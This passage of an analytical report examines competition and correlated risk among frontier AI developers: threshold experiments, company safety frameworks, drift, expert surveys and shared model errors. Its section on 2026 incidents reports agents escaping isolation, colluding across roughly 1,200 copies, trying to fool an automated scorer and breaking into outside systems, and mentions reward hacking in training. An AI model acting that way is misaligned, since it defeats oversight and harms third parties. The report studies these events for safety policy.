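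The students' incentives explain the difference. With a known threshold, a student whose nine partners each give 15 chips can save €15 by paying €6 for her own 15. If the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to her, and the project pays her another €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so most of its value goes to the other students.

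Uncertainty also made the students' promises less reliable. When the threshold was known, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged. When it was uncertain, they pledged an average of 15.8 chips each but gave 7.7, and 82% gave less than they had pledged.

The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. If the threshold can be anywhere in a range of R chips, an extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R, so it is worth €15/R + €0.05 to the student who buys it. This covers the €1 price only if R is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with 300 more students and compared them with two sets of groups from the earlier study:

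| Threshold | Average group contribution | Groups with any chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 153.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 77.2 | 1 of 10 |

As predicted, cooperation broke down when the range of uncertainty about the danger point widened from 10 chips to 20. Better knowledge of a danger point might therefore help little until it is quite precise, when a small improvement could make a large difference.

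Students playing for €15 may behave differently from executives. But inexperience is unlikely to explain the collapse, because the students still gave a substantial amount when the range was wide, whereas purely self-interested players would have given nothing. Companies might cooperate less if they were more self-interested than the students. But they also have the advantage of dealing with one another for years and being able to sign contracts, while the students played for money only once and anonymously.

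AI developers face a harder version of the uncertain game, because nobody can give them a reliable range for the capability at which a model becomes too dangerous. In a separate experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, cooperation suffered most when players did not even know the probabilities of the possible thresholds. This is a problem for the pacing agreements in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. An uncertain threshold may still be better than none, since groups in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was no threshold.

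In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) applies this evidence to AI companies and attributes the collapse to players' doubts about what others will do. He proposes a public register where companies would file plans for responding to specific emergencies. Such plans could help in a crisis, but Barrett and Dannenberg's students already saw one another's pledges. Even a student who was sure that the other nine would give all their chips would have lost money by buying expensive ones herself. Mengesha also proposes bonds that companies would forfeit if they failed to act, which would address this incentive more directly than disclosure. The 2012 experiment contradicts his claim that uncertainty about the consequences of crossing a threshold destroys cooperation.

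The students had nothing to gain from getting ahead of one another, while Domingos and Han's players competed for a prize but faced no risk of a shared disaster. Neither experiment tests the combination of a prize and a shared risk, which frontier developers may face.

### Following the crowd

Players in these games had no private information about the danger, so they could not herd in the strict sense. Cipriani and Guarino (2009) tested for herding with 32 finance professionals. Hansen and Lee (2025) explain in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that earlier experiments of this kind had used students.

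The professionals traded an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see the earlier trades. In the simple cascade model that Bikhchandani and Sharma describe, investors soon start to copy one another because the cost of investing never changes. In the experiment, the price rose when people bought and fell when they sold. Copying earlier traders brought no profit because the price already reflected what they knew. The professionals herded in about 5% of their decisions, although they followed their own signals consistently in only 46%.

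In a second version, copying other traders could be profitable. News about the asset arrived only 15% of the time, and otherwise its value stayed at 50. Traders with a signal knew there was news, but the computer that set the price did not have this information, so it adjusted the price too slowly. These traders could therefore learn more from a run of purchases than from the price. Herding would have been the most profitable choice in 39.5% of the professionals' decisions, but they herded profitably in only 4.1%.

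Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, repeated the experiment with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. In the second version, Hansen and Lee (2026) compared the professionals with models given the ordinary instructions and with models given extra guidance on making the most profitable decision.

| Share of decisions | People | Models | Models told to decide optimally |
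|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herded when it paid | 4.1% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Herded when it did not pay | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Herding would have paid | 39.5% | 36.6% | 81.5% |

With the ordinary instructions, the models avoided herding because they overlooked useful evidence. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw four purchases and one sale, with the price at 62. It calculated that the asset was worth 70 if its signal was good and 30 if it was bad, so it would have sold on a bad signal. Accounting for the earlier trades would have raised those values to 96 and 83, so the model should have bought either way. Companies that use models to make money are likely to correct this mistake, so the 47% may be a better guide than the zero to how such models will behave.

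The models' judgement could also be fragile. When red signals meant good news and green ones bad news, the models followed their signals in only 51% of decisions and did the exact opposite in 25%. Hansen and Lee caution that newer models may behave differently. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a later study of language models trading in simulated markets, concludes that it is hard to know whether such traders will produce a price bubble.

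AI developers might herd more than either group of traders. In the market experiment, each purchase raised the price of the next, which discouraged copying. A training method does not usually become more expensive as more developers adopt it, so a developer who doubts the method has no comparable financial reason to avoid it.

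## What company policies and expert surveys show about competitive pressure

The largest AI companies have partly stated in writing how they would respond to rivals. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all used these frameworks to address what happens if competitors are less careful.

### What a careless rival changes

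OpenAI's policy addresses competitive pressure most directly. In the April 2025 update to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, and it would announce any adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

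Anthropic no longer needs permission to relax its promises, because it has dropped most of the promises this would apply to. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

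If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead first. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is level with Anthropic, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. If there were four such competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all four are careful would be only about 66%. The promise to match them would therefore not apply about a third of the time, even if Anthropic could see their safeguards perfectly.

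Anthropic could then justify going ahead by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If it relies on this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. A decision in which the argument plays a major role needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board.

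Google DeepMind's position is less specific. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every company with comparably dangerous models uses them.

| Company | Situation | What the company may do | Main limits |
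|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | Public notice, no meaningful rise in overall risk, safeguards still stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic | A competitor is about level and lacks strong safeguards | Go ahead on a marginal-risk argument | Analysis of competitors, approval by the board and the trust |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other companies do not adopt similar protocols | Reconsider adopting its own | No specific conditions |

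### How the promises became conditional

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

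That commitment was always conditional. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the 2026 rewrite points out that earlier versions warned the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself unconditionally. Mengesha notes that the older policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. He considers this kind of openness useful but counts the provision as a relaxation of commitments.

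OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and added its clause about rivals in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was among the most criticized parts of the new version.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in its rewritten policy, announced on 24 February, that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the change as basically giving up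 on hard commitments, though he thought it more honest to abandon them openly than to break them silently.

These statements are direct evidence that competition influenced what Anthropic was willing to promise, although a company that found its commitments burdensome for other reasons might also prefer to blame its rivals. They are weaker evidence about what Anthropic will do, because a company can show restraint that it has not promised. Nine months after the rewrite, for example, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

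In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was also rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the decision to a security incident and to the unexpected abilities of a model called Astra. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to rate the model.

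### How one lapse could spread

Suppose five developers each have a clause like OpenAI's and safeguards that an outside assessor would rate 8 out of 10. If one developer let its safeguards slip to 3, the clause's requirement to stay more protective than that rival would allow the other four to drop to 4. If all four did, the industry average would fall from 8 to 3.8, although only one company had broken with the common standard.

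OpenAI's other main condition, that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, should prevent this. How well it works depends on the type of danger. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. Once one such model is easy to get, a second adds little risk, so a marginal-risk argument is fairly convincing.

Accidents are different because each careless developer adds another chance of one. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model, and a careless one has a 5% chance.

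| Careless developers out of five | Chance of at least one accident per year | Increase from the last developer to relax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | – |
| 1 | 8.7% | 3.8 points |
| 2 | 12.4% | 3.7 points |
| 3 | 16.0% | 3.5 points |
| 4 | 19.4% | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 22.6% | 3.3 points |

The second developer to relax its safeguards increases the existing danger by about 42%, but the fifth by only about 17%. If each developer compares its own contribution with the danger already present, relaxing seems easier to justify as more developers do it. Developers could avoid this mistake by asking what would happen if everyone in their position made the same decision.

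A conditional promise might also prevent the first lapse, much as the threat of renewed racing sustains pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A developer would gain less from weakening its safeguards if it expected others to do the same. But the companies' clauses allow them to relax their safeguards and don't commit them to it, so the threat is weak.

### Drift that nobody decides on

A company can also lower its standards without using a clause, or without noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when people break a safety norm, nothing goes wrong, and the breach gradually becomes normal. She developed the idea by studying the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had known for years that seals in its booster rockets were eroding, but each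 successful flight made the erosion seem more acceptable. Managers had once had to show that a launch was safe, but by the night before *Challenger*'s launch, the engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that it was unsafe.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the same drift. It compares *Challenger* with two other thoroughly investigated failures. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, operators had got used to handling small faults informally and not reporting them. Boeing, under pressure from a new Airbus, modified its old 737 and let flight-control software depend on a single sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees had carried out much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf.

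From these cases and earlier research, Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of drift: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, poor sharing of safety information within the organisation, and weakening independent oversight. They look for the same causes in AI companies, which compete to release models and treat deployment without incident as evidence that their tests work. Safety researchers have resigned over their employers' priorities. The companies also write and enforce their own frameworks, an arrangement Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft.

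The method can show how drift leads to disaster but not how often it does. Barkett and colleagues chose only organisations that had failed, because investigators rarely get such detailed access to the others. An airline or a power station may have faced the same pressures for decades without a serious accident. They acknowledge this limit, and note that AI companies are much more aware of their technology's risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in every industry it covered, including oil and gas, rail and health care. But researchers interested in drift may tend to study places where it is easy to find.

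Drift mainly raises each company's own chance of failure, which is a level effect. It can spread between companies because AI has few established safety standards, so common practice becomes the standard. If one developer drops a test and nothing happens, others may conclude that the test was unnecessary. That would be a poor inference, because even at the 2% yearly risk in the earlier five-developer example, most years would pass without a disaster.

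### What 272 experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

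For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. One of the risks, "competitive dynamics", was that AI developers or states racing for an advantage would be more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

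The experts considered two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments carried on as before. In the other, they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
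| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, a larger proportional drop than for the other three risks. Competitive dynamics started lowest of the four, so the difference isn't explained by Saeri and colleagues' caution that risks with high initial ratings have more room to fall. The experts may believe that races are relatively easy to restrain. However, the survey did not specify what the practical efforts would be, so some experts may have imagined an industry-wide agreement and others only better testing.

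The figures are also less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the 16.6% estimate runs from 12.0% to 21.6% and reflects only the variation among the experts who took part. Experts who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than those who don't. Each expert rated only the risks in their own areas of expertise, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

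The survey is therefore evidence that many specialists take the level effect seriously. Nobody asked the experts how likely several developers were to fail together, so they did not estimate the coincidence effect. They assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition could weaken both at once, since companies that find precautions costly also have a reason to lobby for looser rules.

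### The race to the top

Competition can also raise standards. The race to the top is the claim that one firm's good safety practice pushes its rivals to match it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect, and rivals can directly adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

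This incentive is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. It resembles the one in Tsoy's model, where customers avoid unsafe products, except that the pressure comes from employees. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruitment, and he has an interest in the conclusion because the argument helps justify Anthropic's decision to build frontier models. He also acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

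The spread of safety frameworks is probably the strongest case of imitation raising standards among AI developers. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. GovAI counts 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's, and notes that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws may now require companies that had no interest in Anthropic's example to follow parts of it.

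Some of these companies might have written frameworks anyway. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Anthropic's policy gave governments a model of what to ask for, so it is hard to separate the policy's influence from that of the governments.

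Publishing a framework also does not by itself make a model safer. As Mengesha describes, the early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to withhold models that lacked the required safeguards. These commitments were the most demanding part of the frameworks. All three companies have since made their positions depend to some extent on what rivals do, so exceptions have spread among them along with good practice.

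Anthropic's current policy includes a limited race to the top. If a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so. This suggests that imitation works best for safeguards that require little sacrifice. Delaying a model is a greater sacrifice, and a company that does so may lose the lead that made others want to copy it.

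### Copying, racing or reading the same news

When several companies make similar changes, it can be hard to tell whether they are copying one another, racing, or responding to the same news. Economists call a version of this difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together cannot tell from the movement alone which one is causing it. In AI, new laws are one shared cause. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets requirements in California and the European Union. Other companies under the same laws could produce similar documents without having read OpenAI's.

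The order and timing of changes can help, because each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What changes should follow | Who should move first | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A rival's new policy or practice | Companies that others consider well informed | Stricter or looser |
| Racing | A rival's release or gain in capability | Companies afraid of falling behind | Looser or faster |
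| Common news | A public incident, research finding or law | No regular leader | Depends on the news |

Barkett and colleagues propose a similar test for drift but have not yet run it. They suggest coding the direction of every published policy revision and comparing the revision dates with those of incidents and rival releases. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, whereas if they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, with more permissive wording and more firmly established exceptions for what rivals do.

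Anthropic's revisions show why the test will be difficult. In October 2024 the company extended the time between full evaluations from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had put frequent testing ahead of better testing, and disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days late. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to withstand sophisticated insiders. It said the threats in question did not depend much on theft by insiders. Eight days after that change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Both revisions made the policy less demanding, as normalization would predict, but both also had a reasonable explanation based on experience or analysis.

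Other revisions were stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The February 2026 rewrite is the only revision for which Anthropic gives other developers' behaviour as the main reason, and it was responding to a situation it expected, not one that had occurred. Checking only for a competitive event shortly before each revision would miss this case.

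Such a test would also find many coincidences. Suppose rivals release important models at random times, about once a month on average. Any given date then has a 37% chance of falling within two weeks after a release, so about three of Anthropic's eight revisions would fall in these periods by chance. At least six would have to do so for the probability of that many coincidences to be below 5%.

Internal dates would be more informative than publication dates, because a company may spend months drafting a policy. Suppose one developer discovers a flaw in a common safety test, keeps it secret, and changes its own testing. If a rival makes the same change after seeing the new policy but before learning of the flaw, it is probably copying. If the rival makes the change only after the flaw becomes public, it may be responding to the news.

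Unexpected delays could help show whether developers are racing. If a chip shortage delays one developer's model, its rivals learn nothing new about safety, but they have less reason to hurry. If they then extend their own safety tests, competition was probably keeping those tests short. Researchers would need each company's planned and actual testing times, which developers seldom publish but an evaluator embedded in the company could collect.

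## Shared methods and similar failures across companies

Developers can also have similar failures without racing or copying each other. They train their models in similar ways and on much of the same public text, so a weakness in one company's model may also appear in its rivals' models. Researchers have looked for shared mistakes in models' test answers. In a series of incidents in 2026, models from four companies entered outside organisations' computer systems.

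### Wrong in the same way

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers counted only questions that both got wrong.

A set of results from the AI platform Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a Stanford University set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. The comparison with random picking probably exaggerates the models' similarity, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who made mistakes would tend to choose those too.

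Models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same basic design or were similar in size. On the Hugging Face questions, having the same company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and having the same design raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In the Stanford results, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both missed, instead of 60%. This may be because accurate models miss only the hardest questions, including some whose official answers are wrong.

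Outsiders may not know how much developers share. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Shared errors also make one model a poor check on another. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

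*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample answered wrongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events, and found that the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as possible causes.

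The forecasting result is weaker evidence than it looks. If two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance and it happens, both have erred in the same direction, even if 50% was the best possible forecast. If every outcome were decided by a fair coin toss, and their forecasts varied independently around 50%, typically by 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86 without any shared flaw in their methods.

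### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can leave them worse off as a group even if the algorithm improves each one's decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for firms that hire from the same pool of applicants.

In a hypothetical example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's managers rank the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, and their mistakes are independent of the other firm's. A screening program is more accurate, ranking her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

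| Who uses the program | Each firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | 44% |
| One firm | 50.5% for that firm, 40.5% for the other |
| Both firms | 42.5% |

Ordinary use of a good hiring program is enough to put two firms in a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better with the program whatever the other does, but when both use it, both do worse than if neither had. If the first firm misses the excellent applicant, a second firm that relies on its own managers has a 70% chance of finding her. That chance is only 50% if both firms use the program, because the second firm uses the same flawed list.

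Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with real résumés. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, that figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the applicants rejected by every firm may have been poorly suited to the job, however. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest loss that shared advice can cause in one kind of hiring market, and concludes that the risk there does not seem grave.

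An outside company that specialises in testing AI models may build better tests than any developer could alone. But if several developers hire the same company, its mistakes can affect them all.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident began in July, during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's.

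*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, or copies of models working on separate tasks, had found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

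OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how its models had entered the systems of three organisations. All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that also worked for OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The other companies then disclosed similar cases.

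| Developer | Where it happened | How the models got online | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal tests, July | Models got past the isolation | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Irregular's tests, four incidents from January onwards | Configuration error | 30 July and September |
| OpenAI | Irregular's tests | Configuration error | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute's tests, July | Testers allowed access | August |
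| Meta | Irregular's tests | Configuration error | 5 August |
| Google | Irregular's tests, May | Configuration error | September |

In the Google case, Gemini models entered three companies' systems but reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 cases in which models took unauthorised action on the live internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that two of these involved its model.

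### What the companies blame

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detailed explanations, and they overlap considerably.

| Contributing factor | OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced safeguards during tests | Yes | Yes |
| Persistence when a task seemed blocked | Yes | Yes |
| Inadequate monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| Unauthorised cooperation between agents | Yes | No |
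| Misreading evidence that a target was real | Not a main cause | Yes |

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack, which suggests that impossible tasks without a safe way to give up were a major cause of the attack. Several of Anthropic's models also looked for targets outside the test after failing to reach the intended one.

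In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend). In September, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers replayed the case with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

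Meta and Google have said much less. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Meta's model had behaved much like other companies' models, and promised a full retrospective. Google said its models stopped each intrusion once they determined the target was a real company.

### How much the shared tests explain

The evidence that shared tests cause similar failures is unusually direct. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company invented a name for a fictional target without realising that it matched a real website. Several customers' models then attacked that website. Irregular says that the later disclosures all concern this problem and are not materially separate incidents. Several developers' failures can therefore have a single cause at a common supplier, a real example of the coincidence effect.

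Irregular's account does not cover all the incidents. The three that Anthropic disclosed in July came from three different scenarios, and the UK institute's tests and the Hugging Face attack did not involve Irregular's error. Developers also test in similar ways even when they use different testers. To measure what a model can do, they often remove the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that its normal instructions and controls could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the test.

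A faulty test gives a model the opportunity to attack a real target but does not explain why the model does so. Irregular argues that its incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because most frontier models could have broken into the poorly protected site. That argument concerns ability, and a model with the same ability could still stop to check whether it had permission.

### Training, people and publicity

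Similar training is the most worrying explanation because it could affect many situations besides these tests. Frontier developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A model may also earn the reward by cheating, which can make it more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

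Anthropic's evidence is less clear. The company found biased reasoning in its training records, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. The two companies examined different behaviours, so their findings neither contradict each other nor establish a common cause.

Models from one company can also behave very differently. When Anthropic recreated part of its most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even if developers share their general methods, differences in training still seem to affect behaviour a great deal.

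People who move between companies could carry training methods with them. None of the companies names this as a cause, and an incident report would be unlikely to reveal it. To check for it, researchers would need to know who had moved and whether a developer's methods changed afterwards.

Increased reporting explains much of the timing of the announcements. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found cases from earlier in the year. According to Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who has chronicled the incidents, Google knew about its incidents in July but disclosed them only in September, after a newspaper asked. The burst of announcements from July to September is therefore poor evidence that dangerous behaviour suddenly became more common.

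But publicity cannot explain why the incidents happened, and there were signs of a shared weakness before July. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR judged that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, though not ones that would be hard to stop. METR let companies withdraw without public notice and tried not to invite comparisons between them, so the report gives little indication of which developer had the greater problem.

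In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. This caution is reasonable while the causes remain unclear, even without proof that the companies' methods are equally dangerous, because a developer that wrongly assumed it could not fail the same way would be making a serious mistake.

### Why a few incidents cannot settle the question

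The number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how many tests it runs and how thoroughly it searches them. Anthropic's first review found six problematic runs among 141,006. If another company had the same underlying rate and ran 20,000 similar tests, it would have about a 43% chance of finding none, assuming the runs were independent.

Anthropic's first review missed the set of records that contained its fourth incident. The company later searched about 481 million records for others, though even a search that large can miss cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's published model reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. That difference may reflect what the two companies publish more than how their models behave.

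How an incident ended is also weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, but in replays it usually continued. Google's models may have been more careful, or their outcomes may also have been due to chance.

The UK institute's tests come closer to a fair comparison because they put two developers' models in the same setting. But calculating rates from OpenAI's two cases and the other developer's 17 would require knowing how often each model took the test. The cases were also not independent, since OpenAI's model used an access credential that the other developer's agent had left in public.

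METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious, The Decoder reported. Researchers could also run every developer's models through tests built by several companies. If most models failed only one company's tests, the likely cause would be the tests themselves. If only one developer's models failed all the tests, the likely cause would be that developer's methods. If every developer's models failed all the tests, that would suggest a shared cause, and retraining a model with one method changed could then help identify it.

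## Shared investment and financing among AI companies

AI companies share investors, lenders and suppliers, and a supplier is often an investor as well. This is almost literally systemic risk in the financial sense, because one company's failure to pay its bills could damage the others even if no AI system caused harm. The same financing may also push developers to move faster, since slowing down is expensive for a company that has borrowed on the promise of growth.

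### Spending and borrowing

Four companies do much of the spending on data centres. Google and Meta build frontier models themselves, while Amazon and Microsoft have invested in companies that do. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that the four together put more than $210 billion into buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year have also grown:

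| Company | Planned 2026 spending, as of January | Planned 2026 spending, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

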